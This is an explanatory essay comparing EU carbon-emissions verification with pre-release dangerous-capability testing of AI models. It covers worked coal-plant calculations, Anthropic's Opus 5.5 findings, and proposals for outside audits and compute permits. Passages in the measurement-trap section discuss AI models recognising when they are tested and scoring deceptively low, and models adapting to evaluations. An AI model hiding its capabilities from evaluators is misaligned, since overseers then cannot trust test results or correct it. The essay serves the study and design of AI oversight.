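# Where emissions monitoring and verification breaks down as an analogy for AI testing

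## How carbon dioxide emissions are verified and how AI models are tested

Under emissions trading, a government caps the total greenhouse gas that a group of companies may release. Each company must hand over one permit, called an allowance, for every tonne it emits, and companies can buy and sell allowances. The EU Emissions Trading System covers power stations, steelworks, cement kilns and other large industrial sites, along with aviation and shipping. The company that runs a plant, called the operator, works out the plant's emissions and reports them each year. An accredited outside body, called the verifier, checks the report, and a public regulator relies on the checked figure. The term emissions verification covers this whole cycle.

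Companies that train AI models (developers) test them before release for dangerous capabilities, meaning abilities that could enable severe harm, such as helping with biological weapons or hacking autonomously. Outside bodies (external evaluators) run further tests or check the developers' tests. Some people have proposed organising this work like emissions verification, with the developer as the operator and an outsider as the verifier. How well the analogy holds depends on what operators and developers measure and what an outsider can check afterwards.

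### One year in the EU system

An operator needs an approved monitoring plan before the monitoring period begins, according to the European Commission's *Annual compliance cycle*. The plan lists the fuels and materials that enter the plant, the meters that measure them, how staff take samples for the laboratory, and the formula that converts the readings into tonnes of carbon dioxide (CO2). The monitoring rules in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2018/2066* (2018) bar an operator from switching methods because the results are unfavourable. A new fuel, a new source of emissions or a change in the type of calculation needs the regulator's approval. An operator who is unsure of getting approval must monitor under the old and new plans in parallel and keep both sets of results.

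The operator monitors its emissions from 1 January to 31 December. By the following 31 March, it must write its annual emissions report, obtain the verifier's opinion and submit both to the regulator. By 30 September, nine months into the next monitoring year, it must surrender allowances equal to its verified emissions through the Union Registry, an electronic system of accounts.

The regulator approves the plan, may inspect the plant to check that the installed meters match it, and may spot-check reports that a verifier has already passed. If an operator submits no acceptable report, the regulator sets the figure itself, using a conservative estimate that will not understate emissions. An operator short of allowances pays €100, adjusted for inflation, for each missing tonne, and the authorities publish its name. The authorities can also correct a verified figure when an error surfaces months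 later.

### From coal to tonnes of CO2

An operator can count CO2 without ever taking a sample of it. The carbon in a fuel either leaves the plant as gas or stays behind in something solid or liquid, so good records of the fuel give the emissions by arithmetic. For burning fuel, the standard calculation is:

emissions = fuel energy × emission factor × oxidation factor

Fuel energy is the quantity of fuel multiplied by its net calorific value, which is the heat released when a tonne of it burns completely. The emission factor is the tonnes of CO2 emitted per unit of that energy, assuming all the fuel burns. The oxidation factor corrects for carbon that does not burn. If 1% of the carbon remains in the ash, the oxidation factor is 0.99.

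This formula becomes awkward at sites such as integrated steelworks and chemical plants, where a good deal of the carbon leaves inside the products. Operators there can use a mass balance, which adds up the carbon that enters and subtracts the carbon that leaves in products and waste:

emissions = 3.664 × (carbon in − carbon out)

The 3.664 comes from chemistry. A molecule of CO2 weighs 3.664 times as much as the carbon atom inside it, so each tonne of carbon that burns becomes 3.664 tonnes of CO2. Article 25 of the monitoring regulation fixes the number for everybody. (It also multiplies by the fossil share of the carbon, which lets qualifying biomass count as zero. For coal the share is one.)

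Both methods need the quantity of fuel used during the year, but many plants have no meter at the furnace to measure it. Their operators do know how much fuel they bought and how much they have in stock. Under Article 27(2), they take the quantity received, subtract anything moved out of the plant, add the stock at the start of the year, and subtract the stock at the end.

For example, a hypothetical coal plant receives 500,000 tonnes of coal in a year and sends none elsewhere. Its yard holds 40,000 tonnes at the start of the year and 60,000 at the end. The laboratory finds that the coal is 65% carbon by weight, and 2,000 tonnes of carbon remain in the ash.

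| Quantity | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Coal burned | 500,000 + 40,000 − 60,000 | 480,000 t |
| Carbon in that coal | 480,000 × 0.65 | 312,000 t |
| CO2 if all the carbon burned | 312,000 × 3.664 | 1,143,168 t |
| CO2 that the ash carbon would have made | 2,000 × 3.664 | 7,328 t |
| Reported emissions | 1,143,168 − 7,328 | 1,135,840 t |

A real coal plant would more likely use the standard formula and account for the ash with the oxidation factor. Suppose each tonne of this coal gives off 25 gigajoules. The year's coal then holds 12,000 terajoules, the emission factor is 95.264 tonnes of CO2 per terajoule, and the oxidation factor is 1 minus 2,000/312,000, or about 0.9936. Multiplying these three figures without rounding again gives 1,135,840 tonnes of CO2.

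That agreement is less reassuring than it looks. The emission factor comes from the same laboratory analysis of carbon, and the coal tonnage comes from the same weighing, so an error in either goes straight through both formulas. (An operator can also measure CO2 in the chimney stack, and agreement between stack measurements and fuel records is worth more, because the instruments differ.)

Ash can make little difference to a plant's reported emissions. The European Commission's guide gives the example of a plant that burns 182,000 tonnes of lignite, a soft brown coal, in eight batches. The lignite contains 60,335 tonnes of carbon and the ash only 229, so the oxidation factor, the share of carbon burned, is 99.62% and emissions are 220,260 tonnes of CO2. An operator may skip the ash analysis and set the factor to 100%. It then surrenders slightly more allowances than it needs to, which regulators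 accept. The invented plant would have to surrender an extra 7,328 allowances a year, which are probably worth enough to pay for a laboratory.

### How accurate the figures have to be

The EU rules set accuracy requirements in tiers. The quantity of fuel burned has four tiers, with maximum uncertainties over the year of ±7.5%, ±5%, ±2.5% and ±1.5%. These percentages define a range around the measured value that should contain the true value with 95% confidence. Other inputs, such as the fuel's carbon content, have their own tiers, which range from standard published values at the lowest to laboratory analysis at the highest.

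The tier an operator must meet depends on the size of the plant. The materiality level, which is the size above which a verifier treats a misstatement as significant, also depends on the size of the plant.

| Average yearly emissions | Materiality level | Accuracy for a major liquid fuel | Where that is infeasible or too costly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 50,000 t (category A) | 5% | ±5% | ±7.5% |
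| 50,000 to 500,000 t (category B) | 5% | ±1.5% | down to ±5% |
| Above 500,000 t (category C) | 2% | ±1.5% | ±2.5% |

A formula determines whether better equipment is "too costly". The operator multiplies the gain in accuracy by the fuel's emissions and by a reference price of €80 per tonne, then compares the result with the equipment's extra yearly cost. In the guide's example, a better meter costs an extra €6,000 a year and moves the operator from an uncertainty of 2.8% to the 2.5% tier. On 120,000 tonnes of emissions, that gain is worth €28,800, so the operator has to buy the meter.

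The invented plant falls in category C, and the same top tier of ±1.5% applies to its coal. That allows an uncertainty of 7,200 tonnes of coal, or about 17,100 tonnes of CO2. The operator must include the uncertainty of the stock measurement when storage can hold 5% or more of a year's fuel. This plant's yard can hold 60,000 tonnes, which is 12.5% of the coal it burns in a year, so the rule applies. The ash is small enough for the lightest treatment, a conservative estimate with no tier.

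### What the verifier does

The operator hires and pays the verifier, which creates a conflict of interest. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2018/2067* (2018) therefore requires the verifier to be independent of both the operator and the regulator, and to work with "professional scepticism". A national accreditation body decides whether the verifier is competent and supervises it afterwards. The regulation also requires the contract to let the verifier charge for more time if errors turn up, which removes one reason to stop looking. Before the verifier issues its report, a reviewer who took no part in the checks must go through the whole file.

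Under Article 15, the verifier checks whether the numbers are plausible by looking for outliers, gaps and odd trends. Auditors call these checks analytical procedures. At the invented plant, the verifier might compare the 480,000 tonnes of coal with last year's figure and with the electricity the plant sold. If the plant sold 10% more electricity while using 5% less coal, the operator has to explain why and provide evidence.

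Under Article 16, the verifier traces reported figures back to their primary source, compares them with outside data, reconciles totals and repeats calculations. For the coal plant, this could mean matching delivery notes to the supplier's invoices, reading the surveys of the coal heap from the start and end of the year, pulling the laboratory's carbon analyses and redoing the calculation. The verifier can do this because the European Commission's monitoring regulation requires operators to document their data so that someone else can reproduce the result. The verifier also visits the site to see the meters at work and to check that no source of emissions is missing from the plan, since recalculating the reported figures would not reveal an unlisted boiler.

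Article 23 sets the materiality levels. The invented plant's level is 2% of its reported emissions, or about 22,700 tonnes of CO2, which is what burning roughly 9,500 tonnes of coal emits. Suppose the surveyors put the closing heap at 60,000 tonnes, as the report states, but it held only 50,000. The plant then burned 10,000 tonnes more coal than it reported and understated its emissions by 23,816 tonnes of CO2. This exceeds the plant's level, so the misstatement is material and the verifier cannot pass the report until the operator corrects it.

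The operator must correct every misstatement that the verifier reports, even those below the materiality threshold. The verifier may also judge one of these smaller misstatements to be material because of its nature or circumstances. Measurement uncertainty within the limits of the approved plan does not count as a misstatement. For example, a scale that reads 1% high is acceptable if the plan permits that much uncertainty, but if a clerk leaves out 1% of the deliveries, the operator must correct the error.

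The verifier gives one of four opinions: the report is satisfactory, it contains material misstatements that the operator did not correct, the scope of the work was too limited for a clean opinion, or departures from the plan leave too much unclear for one. A satisfactory opinion carries "reasonable assurance", which the European Commission defines as a high but not absolute level of assurance, expressed positively. "Positively" means that the verifier states that the report is free from material misstatement, whereas in a weaker form of audit the auditor would state only that they came across nothing wrong.

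Such a statement is possible because the coal plant emitted a definite number of tonnes of carbon dioxide, regardless of who measured it or how badly, and because an outsider can read the evidence for that number in weighbridge tickets, invoices and laboratory sheets.

### How a developer tests for a dangerous capability

A capability test begins with a task. Suppose a developer wants to know whether a model could break into computer networks without human help. Its testers build 100 practice networks, each with a hidden file that contains a random string of characters, and the task is to bring back the string. (This example, like the coal plant, is invented.)

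A language model on its own only produces text, so the testers also need a harness, which is software that gives the model tools, memory and a budget during a test. Here the harness passes the model's commands to the practice network, returns the output, keeps notes between steps and stops after 200 commands. A short program then compares the model's answer with the hidden string. Suppose the model finds 38 of 100 strings.

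Most testers would then try to raise the score, because the test is meant to find the most that the model can do. This is called elicitation. The testers might rewrite the instructions, add a tool for scanning networks, raise the limit to 1,000 commands and allow five attempts at each network. The score rises to 57. Both scores are accurate, and the model and networks are the same. The higher score matters more for a decision about safety, because an attacker could put in the same work.

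Refusals can also distort test results. Developers train their models to decline harmful requests, and a model that declines a task scores zero on it even if it could have done it. Testers can avoid this by using a version that has had less of that training. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, which reports the company's pre-release tests of the model, includes an evaluation of how well a model can plan and run a simulated covert influence campaign. Anthropic ran it on a "helpful-only" variant with reduced safety training. The variant was more capable than the earlier Claude Opus 5 and slightly less capable than Claude Mythos 5.1, another of the company's models.

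The developer then compares its results with a capability threshold, a level of dangerous capability at which its own policy or a law requires stronger safeguards. Calculation alone usually can't settle this comparison. A threshold for hacking might be the ability to break into a well-defended company network unaided. Breaking into 57 of 100 practice networks is evidence about that ability, but there is no fixed factor for converting one into the other, like the 3.664 used to convert carbon to carbon dioxide. Weapons capabilities are even harder to assess because no developer can test a model's advice by having someone follow it to build a working weapon. Testers instead use substitutes, such as written questions or single steps of the laboratory work, and then judge what the results imply for the whole process.

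If the developer concludes that a model has reached the threshold, it adds safeguards such as classifiers (separate programs that screen requests and answers and block some), restricted access for certain uses, and tighter security around the model's files.

Developers also test how a model tends to behave when left to act. Anthropic's automated behavioural audit, for example, puts Claude through thousands of simulated scenarios. Capability tests measure what a model can do, such as help to make a weapon, so neither kind of test can replace the other.

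### What Anthropic found for Claude Opus 5.5

Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September 2026. Anthropic's policy has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. CB-1 concerns help with making existing weapons, and CB-2 concerns new ones. The company decided to treat Opus 5.5 as having CB-1 but not CB-2 capabilities. Treating a model as having a capability commits the developer to the corresponding safeguards but does not establish how far the model exceeds the threshold.

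Anthropic argued that Opus 5.5 falls short of the CB-2 threshold by comparing it with Mythos 5.1. It had already judged that Mythos 5.1 fell short because of several weaknesses that it considered disqualifying. Across the company's set of tests, Opus 5.5 differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1 and had not improved on several of those weaknesses. Anthropic concluded that they limit how far the model can stand in for scarce human experts. The comparison is reasonable, though any mistake about Mythos 5.1 carries over to its successor. By contrast, assigning the coal plant to category C takes only arithmetic. Anyone with the plant's verified tonnages for the relevant years can average them and see that the result exceeds 500,000. Two experts with the same Opus 5.5 results could disagree about whether a given weakness disqualifies the model without either having miscalculated.

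Some of Anthropic's thresholds are closer to numerical. On the automation of AI research, the company looked for a sustained doubling in its pace of development that it could attribute to AI, and reported that it found none in its internal measures. But a test score becomes less useful when the test is saturated, meaning that models solve nearly everything in it and the result cannot separate a strong model from a stronger one. In *Claude Opus 5*, a review of the system card for the previous model, the blogger thezvi complained that the tests of autonomy were "fully saturated". In thezvi's view, Anthropic was by then judging autonomy on "vibes". Saturation is a real difficulty for testers. An operator whose coal deliveries outgrow the weighbridge can buy a bigger one, but testers have to invent harder tasks and then persuade people that the new tasks measure the same thing.

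Anthropic also writes its own thresholds. Its *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists an updated threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons among recent changes to the company's policy. The update may be justified, since a threshold written in words needs revising as people learn what the words leave out. A plant operator can't change its thresholds, because the European Commission set the category limits and materiality levels in regulations that bind every plant.

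Because of the CB-1 finding, Opus 5.5 runs with the same expanded biological safeguards as Claude Fable 5 and Fable 5.1. Such safeguards also block legitimate work. According to *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026), Anthropic cut biology blocks on Fable 5 by about 85% in August to reduce false alarms, but kept blocking work in fields such as virology and toxicology that could be used for good or harm. Organisations whose biological research is affected by the safeguards on Opus 5.5 can apply to a life sciences verification programme, according to *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts costs and adds safeguards for autonomous AI* (Help Net Security, 2026). Anthropic reroutes most cybersecurity tasks to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8.

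Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) names METR, a non-profit that studies what advanced AI models can do, and Frontier Design as external evaluators involved before the release. Anthropic reports that external testing on the automation of AI research produced findings consistent with its own conclusion. This is useful evidence. In one respect it goes further than emissions verification, because an evaluator who runs fresh tests on a model produces new data, while a verifier mostly retraces the operator's. But evaluators have a weaker role in the decision. Anthropic weighed the outside results together with its own and decided for itself which thresholds the model had reached. An EU operator must send the verifier's opinion to the regulator along with its report, even if the verifier concludes that the report contains material misstatements.

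## Three views of what AI testing can take from emissions verification

Some researchers want outsiders to have a much firmer role in AI testing than they had for Claude Opus 5.5, closer to that of an emissions verifier. Others propose regulating computing power, which is easier to count than capabilities. A third group doubts that tests of AI models stay reliable long enough to support the usual kind of verification.

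Only the proposal about computing power is modeled on emissions trading. The other arguments draw on finance, aviation and other fields, and the people who made them might not accept extending them to emissions verification.

### Outsiders check what developers claim

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue in *Frontier AI Auditing* that independent auditors should verify developers' claims about safety and security, and evaluate developers' systems and practices against relevant standards. The auditors would have deep access to information that developers don't publish.

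A developer has the model, its training records and the people who built it. Outside assessors usually have a fraction of the developer's staff, tools and computing power, so it makes sense for the developer to do most of the testing. But the developer also wants to release the model. Brundage and colleagues worry that safety teams come under pressure to narrow their tests or sign off early. Even without pressure, members of a close-knit team can persuade each other to dismiss their doubts.

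Publishing more information would solve only part of this. Some of the most important details, such as how a criminal might misuse a model to make a weapon, should stay confidential, and most readers couldn't interpret them anyway. An auditor bound by a confidentiality agreement can read them and publish a conclusion. Similarly, an emissions verifier reviews a plant's invoices so that the regulator doesn't have to.

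In the invented example, a developer's model broke into 57 of 100 practice networks. An auditor with deep access could rerun some of those tests to see whether the developer had conducted them as described, look for unfavourable results the developer left out, and confirm that the tested model is the one customers use. The auditor could also attack the model using its own methods. Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance, the second of which includes checks like these. They would like the leading developers to reach that level in the near term.

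They also want auditors to examine the whole company, because an audit can be right about one model but wrong about the developer's overall risk. An unlisted boiler at the coal plant would pose a similar problem. A developer may have internal-only research models, variants for particular customers, and tools with wider permissions than the public product. It may loosen a filter the week after the audit, or someone may steal the model's files and run them without safeguards.

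There is some direct evidence for the value of outside testing. The UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, both government bodies, tested models before release and found safety problems that the developers then fixed. Much of the rest of the case for outside testing draws on other industries, especially food safety, consumer products, aviation, penetration testing (hiring experts to attack a computer system) and financial auditing. Emissions trading is not among them, though Brundage and colleagues mention vehicle emissions as an example of a field where regulators operate their own test facilities.

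Some of their examples are warnings. Boeing certified 96% of the parts of its 737 MAX itself, and two crashes of that aircraft killed 346 people. Of the Boeing employees who were supposed to represent the regulator's interests, 39% reported undue pressure from management. Hiring an outside firm isn't enough either. The energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, $25 million for auditing and $27 million for consulting, which gave the auditor a strong reason to keep its client happy. EU plant operators also pay their own verifiers. Brundage and colleagues want research into other arrangements, such as payment by insurers or from a regulator-run fund.

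Brundage argues in *The Launch of AVERI* that companies shouldn't "check their own homework" on safety, whether AI turns out to be a normal technology or an unusually dangerous one. He cofounded AVERI, a non-profit that promotes AI auditing and so has a stake in the idea, though it doesn't intend to become a large auditor itself.

Current practice falls far short of the proposal. At the end of 2025, most evaluators had only the access ordinary users have. An emissions verifier with equivalent access would have to judge the coal plant's report without entering the plant. Evaluators who received more access typically had it for a few weeks, and sometimes only days, on terms they negotiated privately with the developer.

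### Whether the outsider should be a public body

Stein, Gandhi and colleagues (2024), in *Public vs Private Bodies*, asked who should do the checking. They compared nine auditing regimes, mostly in the United States:

- the airworthiness of civil aircraft
- the authorisation of radio devices
- cybersecurity at nuclear power plants
- cybersecurity at government contractors
- cybersecurity in the bulk power system
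- large online platforms
- the annual reports of public companies
- the risks of financial securities
- medical software

For each one, they looked at who develops the audit, who collects the evidence and who judges it. Public bodies tend to do more of this work when the information is sensitive, when checking compliance is expensive, when the risks are uncertain, and when a failure could badly hurt people outside the company. In aviation, public bodies are heavily involved throughout. For the security of radio devices, private auditors collect and judge the evidence, and public bodies supervise the auditors.

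Emissions verification isn't among the nine regimes, but its mix of private verifiers and public supervision looks more like the arrangement for radio devices. The four conditions suggest why this suits a coal plant. The plant's delivery notes wouldn't help anyone build a weapon, checking them is fairly cheap, the chemistry is settled, and an error of a few thousand tonnes harms no particular person noticeably. The opposite is true on all four conditions for a test of whether a model can help make a biological weapon.

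Stein and colleagues therefore recommend that public bodies take a direct part in safety-critical tests of AI models, especially those that require access to a model's internals. Private firms under public oversight could handle audits of governance and security, along with tests that only send a model questions and study its answers. A large jurisdiction such as the EU or the US might need hundreds of public employees for the work. The comparison shows how governments have usually divided the work, but it doesn't measure which regimes prevent the most harm, so it is weaker evidence of how they should divide it.

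Brundage and colleagues prefer a mostly private system under public oversight. They doubt most governments can hire enough specialists or keep up with new models. Brundage also thinks requiring government approval before deployment will rarely, if ever, be right for AI. Both groups would still have developers test and somebody else check.

### Permits for computing power

In *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI*, published by the World Economic Forum in February 2026, Christoph proposes treating training compute roughly as emissions trading treats carbon dioxide. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model.

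Christoph starts with the EU's carbon market, which launched in 2005. Regulators handed out too many permits, and the price crashed. They then tightened the cap, and the emissions the market covers have now fallen by roughly 47%. Christoph thinks AI policy is where climate policy was before the carbon market. Companies make voluntary commitments, but their incentives stay the same. A carbon market changes incentives because it puts a price on something regulators can measure.

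Compute looks like a good candidate for the same treatment. The most powerful AI systems need many chips and a lot of electricity, and cloud companies already track processor use by the hour for billing. Christoph argues that compute is a physical quantity that outsiders can verify, much as they can measure carbon emissions at the smokestack. He contrasts this with judging what a model can do, which he considers subjective.

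Under his scheme, a regulator would decide which training runs are high-stakes, using the amount of compute and related signs of capability. It would then cap the total compute available for those runs over a given period. Developers would need permits to cover their runs and could trade them. The number of permits would also depend on risk:

permits needed = training compute × risk multiplier

Independent evaluations would inform the multiplier. Suppose two developers each plan a run of 10 units of compute, and a permit costs $2 million. (These numbers are invented, as Christoph gives none.) One has strong safeguards and a multiplier of 0.8, so it needs 8 permits, which cost $16 million. The other has weak safeguards and a multiplier of 1.5, so it needs 15 permits, which cost $30 million. The second developer would save money by matching the first one's safeguards if doing so cost less than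 $14 million. At present, a company that spends money on safeguards may fall behind a competitor that doesn't.

Enforcement would rely on random audits and escalating penalties to make cheating cost more than complying, without monitoring every run as it happens. If a developer could save $10 million by under-reporting a run, and the regulator audited one run in ten and caught every false report it audited, the penalty would have to exceed $100 million to make cheating unprofitable on average. In the EU system, by contrast, a verifier checks every operator's report every year.

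Christoph would spend some of the money from permit auctions on audit and testing capacity in countries that lack it. Most countries have little influence over the few companies that build the most powerful models, and he thinks this would give them some.

He doesn't claim the comparison is exact. "Compute is not harm," he writes, and he would use permits alongside evaluations, incident reports and rules for particular uses. He expects it to be hard to define high-stakes runs, stop developers from splitting a large run into smaller ones below the threshold, and keep the monitoring from becoming government surveillance of private research. Banking regulators face similar problems when they require banks to hold more capital against riskier assets, and he concludes that an imperfect price is better than none.

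That may be right, but the caveat about harm matters more for AI than for carbon. A tonne of carbon dioxide warms the planet by the same amount whichever power station it came from, so a trade between two plants leaves the damage unchanged. But two training runs that use equal compute can produce models with very different abilities. If a careful developer sells permits to a careless one, the danger may grow even though total compute stays under the cap. The risk multiplier is supposed to prevent this, so it is important to set it correctly.

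And the multiplier comes from evaluations, which involve the kind of judgement that Christoph hoped to avoid. In the example, if evaluators disagree about whether the second developer's multiplier should be 1.2 or 1.5, its obligation changes by three permits, whereas a 2% error in counting its compute changes the obligation by only 0.3. Counting compute accurately would still make it harder to hide a large run, but the scheme needs trustworthy capability tests almost as much as outside auditing does.

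### The measurement trap

Gasser, Mayer-Schönberger and Marco argue in *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap* (*Issues in Science and Technology*, summer 2026) that those tests have a deeper problem. They write that the measurements used to verify AI models are "not external to the objects being measured". The same companies, competitive pressures and incentives shape both the models and the tests.

The argument builds on the economist Charles Goodhart's 1975 observation that once people know how they will be assessed, they start to work on the measure instead of what it is meant to track. For example, schools that face standardised exams teach to the test, and a programmer whose boss counts lines of code writes long programs.

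Gasser and colleagues think AI makes this worse because it removes a slow and unreliable step. A school has to work out what the exam rewards, change its lessons and persuade its teachers to adopt the changes. An AI model can adapt without anyone planning it, because test results feed into the reward that the model is trained to increase. They think better tests and stricter procedures help for a while but can't remove the problem.

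Coal is different because, although an operator may lie about it, last year's verification has no effect on the carbon in this year's delivery. Gasser and colleagues' emissions example is Volkswagen, whose engineers wrote software that recognised a laboratory test and changed how the car ran. They don't discuss emissions trading, but if they are right about AI, the comparison with emissions verification fails no matter who does the checking.

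They support the argument with cases in which test questions leaked into training data. OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4, for example, disclosed that several standard benchmarks had ended up in the training set by accident. After such a leak, a higher score may reflect a more capable model or one that has already seen the questions. They also cite evidence that advanced models can recognise when someone is testing them.

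Leaked test questions are good evidence that scores can mislead, but they make a model look more capable than it is. On a test for dangerous capabilities, that error would lead the developer to add safeguards the model didn't need. A score that is too low is more dangerous, and a model that recognises a test could produce one. Evidence that models recognise tests therefore matters more for safety than evidence of leaks.

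Gasser and colleagues also overstate how directly models adapt when they write that models learn from an evaluation while it is under way. Testers normally run a model whose internal settings stay fixed, so it keeps nothing from the test. The adaptation mostly happens between versions, when a developer trains on test material or keeps whichever variant scores best. Developers can limit this, and Brundage and colleagues want them to promise not to view, keep or train on auditors' test material without consent. They also suggest that auditors plant marked data in their tests to reveal whether a developer has broken the promise.

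Such measures would slow the decay of a test but probably wouldn't stop it. Developers still learn which kinds of task outsiders care about, and they can train for those without seeing the questions.

### Tests with an expiry date

Gasser and colleagues still want people to test AI models. They want oversight bodies to expect tests to fail and to learn from the failures.

One of their remedies is to set a fixed procedure for judging a system instead of a fixed target score. This procedure would set out who takes part in the decision, what counts as evidence of harm, and who can raise a concern. They point to US Food and Drug Administration guidance on medical devices that use AI. The guidance calls for a plan, written in advance, that describes how the system will change after release and how to check each change.

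They also want several separate measures instead of one overall score. A company that screens job applicants with software might track how accurately the software picks suitable people, whether it selects different groups at equal rates, and whether it still works on new kinds of applicant. One measure can improve while another declines, and a combined score would hide this.

Of the remedies, the sunset clause departs furthest from emissions verification. A test would expire after a set period unless reviewers showed that it still measured what it was supposed to. For the invented hacking test, they would have to show that success on the practice networks still correlated with the ability to break into real ones. Warning signs would include a sudden jump to near-perfect scores, leading models with nearly identical scores, and gains on the test without matching changes in the real world.

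EU emissions rules ban dropping a method because its results are unfavourable. This keeps reported emissions comparable from year to year and closes off an obvious way to cheat. Expiring tests would give up some of that protection, since a developer with a bad result would have an incentive to claim that the test was out of date. Gasser and colleagues would leave that judgement to periodic independent reviews and use several evaluators with different incentives. They also want a body whose main job is to evaluate the evaluations. They concede that existing institutions can't yet work this way, and they leave the design of new ones largely to future research.

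A regulator may have to decide next week about a model whose tests have just expired. Knowing why the tests failed will help with later models, but it won't settle that decision.

Their closing example is the Hubble Space Telescope, which NASA launched in 1990 with a mirror that was the wrong shape by just over two microns. The contractor had tested the mirror, but its testing instruments were badly calibrated and nobody had made an effective independent check, although one was possible. The example supports their call to examine the instruments. It fits the rest of the argument less well, because the mirror didn't adapt to the test and the blurred pictures soon revealed the mistake.

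### Five questions that divide them

The table gives the answers each position needs. Several answers for permits have two parts because the permit scheme relies on a compute count and on evaluations that set the risk multiplier.

| Question | Outside verification | Compute permits | Measurement trap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can a second measurement check the first? | Yes. An auditor has to be able to catch a wrong capability result. | Yes for compute, and well enough for capabilities to defend the multiplier. | Not for long, because the second test goes stale too. |
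| Can compute stand in for capability? | Either answer will do, since auditors can test capabilities directly. | Yes, closely enough to pick out the high-stakes runs. | No, because no single number captures a model's risks. |
| How far do results depend on the testers' effort? | Little enough that an auditor can tell a thorough test from a weak one. | Not at all for the compute count, and only modestly for the multiplier. | Either answer will do, though heavy dependence would add to the doubts about tests. |
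| Can the tested system hide what it can do? | No, or else auditors with deep access can detect it. | It can't hide the compute used to train it, but hidden abilities would spoil the multiplier. | Yes, at least some of the time. |
| Is checking after the fact soon enough? | It needn't be, provided auditors can also check before release and keep checking. | Yes, because the threat of a later penalty has to deter cheating. | Yes for some failures, because institutions have to survive them to learn from them. |

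## Whether a second measurement can check the first

A coal plant that misreports its emissions risks being caught, because someone else can measure the same carbon at another point. Burning neither creates nor destroys carbon atoms, so all the carbon in the coal ends up in the chimney gas or the ash. Someone who measures the gas should therefore get the same answer as someone who calculates emissions from the fuel records, within the error of their instruments. An outsider checking an AI capability test would need a similar second measurement that should agree with the first.

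### Two routes to the same carbon

A mass balance calculates a plant's emissions as the carbon going in minus the carbon coming out. People sometimes describe it as the check on the plant's reported emissions, but an operator that uses one has determined its emissions only once. Checking that result requires a number from a different source.

A supplier's invoices can provide that number if the operator hasn't already used them for its report. Article 29 of the European Commission's monitoring regulation requires an operator to rely on measurements outside its control, such as invoices from an independent trade partner, if they are at least as accurate as its own, more reliable and less prone to mishandling. The invoices are a second measurement if the invented coal plant weighs its own deliveries. But if the plant takes its tonnage from the invoices, comparing them with the report shows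 only whether the staff copied the numbers correctly.

Article 46 requires an operator that measures CO2 in the stack to also calculate its emissions from its fuels and materials and compare the two figures. The calculation doesn't have to meet the accuracy tiers, so it is a fairly rough check.

The two figures aren't always fully independent. A stack measurement multiplies the concentration of CO2 in the gas by the flow of gas up the chimney. Article 43 allows the operator to calculate that flow from the materials entering the plant. An error in the fuel records could then affect both figures.

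The regulation also covers what happens when two measurements disagree. When one plant sends gas containing CO2 to another, both can measure the amount transferred. If the uncertainty of their methods can explain a difference between the two figures, both plants report the average. Otherwise, they must reconcile the figures through conservative adjustments that the regulator approves. This works because both plants are measuring the same gas, so there is one correct amount.

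### How well fuel and stack agree

The United States is a good place to test whether a second measurement can check the first, because two federal agencies publish emissions for the same power plants. The Energy Information Administration (EIA) calculates emissions from fuel use, while the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) uses instruments in the stack for most large plants.

*Comparison of Two U.S. Power-Plant Carbon Dioxide Emissions Data Sets* (Ackerman and Sundquist, 2008) compares the agencies' figures for 2004. *Carbon dioxide emission tallies for 210 U.S. coal-fired power plants* (Quick, 2013) makes a narrower comparison of plants that burned almost only coal. *Bias present in US federal agency power plant CO2 emissions data* (Gurney and colleagues, 2016) covers nine years of monthly figures.

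| Comparison | Plants | Gap across all plants | Gap at single plants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ackerman and Sundquist, all plants, 2004 | 2,900 | 3.5% of the total | 16.9% on average |
| Ackerman and Sundquist, stack against fuel, 2004 | 828 | 1.4% of the total | 16.6% on average |
| Quick, coal only, 2009 | 210 | 0.7% on average | up to about 10.8% for 95% of plants |
| Gurney and colleagues, 2001–2009 | US power plants | median under 3% | above about 6% in monthly figures at nearly half of plants |

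The two measurements agree well on total emissions but not on emissions from individual plants. Overestimates at some plants cancel underestimates at others, so the national figure looks much more accurate than the plant figures behind it. In ASU News' *Power-plant data flawed, ASU team finds* (2016), Gurney blamed the habit of examining power-plant emissions only in aggregate.

Some of the gap in the full set of 2,900 plants comes from how the two agencies count emissions, not how they measure them. The EPA database counted the CO2 from burning wood and other biomass as zero and reduced the figure for plants that burn solid waste by 70%. The EIA apparently did neither. The 828 plants in the second row are a better test of the two methods because they burn coal, oil or gas, so these adjustments don't affect them. One set of their figures comes from measurements at the stack and the other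 from fuel.

Ackerman and Sundquist also found 898 plants where the two agencies' figures differed by only 1.9% on average. Both agencies had started from the same fuel records, so Ackerman and Sundquist warn against treating the close match as agreement between independent measurements.

Researchers disagree about whether to trust stack measurements or fuel calculations. Quick favours fuel calculations. Plants' emissions per unit of electricity were 30% more spread out when the emissions were measured at the stack, and a statistical comparison of the two sets of rates also pointed to errors in the stack data. The most likely source of error is the measurement of gas flow. Plants calibrate their CO2 sensors every day against bottled gas of known composition, but nobody has a large, precisely known volume of flue gas for calibrating a flow meter. Inspectors have to check the meter against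 another method of measuring flow, and one of the approved methods can read high when the gas swirls. Plants that used only that method did report more CO2 than was calculated from their fuel, but biased flow readings explained less than half of the extra spread.

Gurney and colleagues concluded that it wasn't possible to tell whether one data set was at fault or both.

Investigating the gaps can reveal specific mistakes. *Systematic Error and Uncertain Carbon Dioxide Emissions from USA Power Plants* (2019) covers 1,065 plants and corrects the EPA figures to account for generating units whose emissions had gone unreported, much like the unlisted boiler in the earlier example. It corrects the EIA figures for faulty emission factors, among other things. About 11% of the plants could not be corrected objectively, and at some of those the two figures differed by more than 20%.

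So measuring CO2 at the stack is a cruder check than the chemistry suggests. At the invented coal plant, a gap of 10.8% would be about 122,700 tonnes of CO2, while misjudging the coal heap caused an error of only 23,816 tonnes. A stack instrument of the kind Quick studied would probably have missed that error, though European plants may do better. The verifier would be much more likely to find it by checking the heap surveys and delivery notes. The stack measurement can still reveal a large error, because both figures are supposed to be tonnes of the same gas and a large gap means someone has made a mistake.

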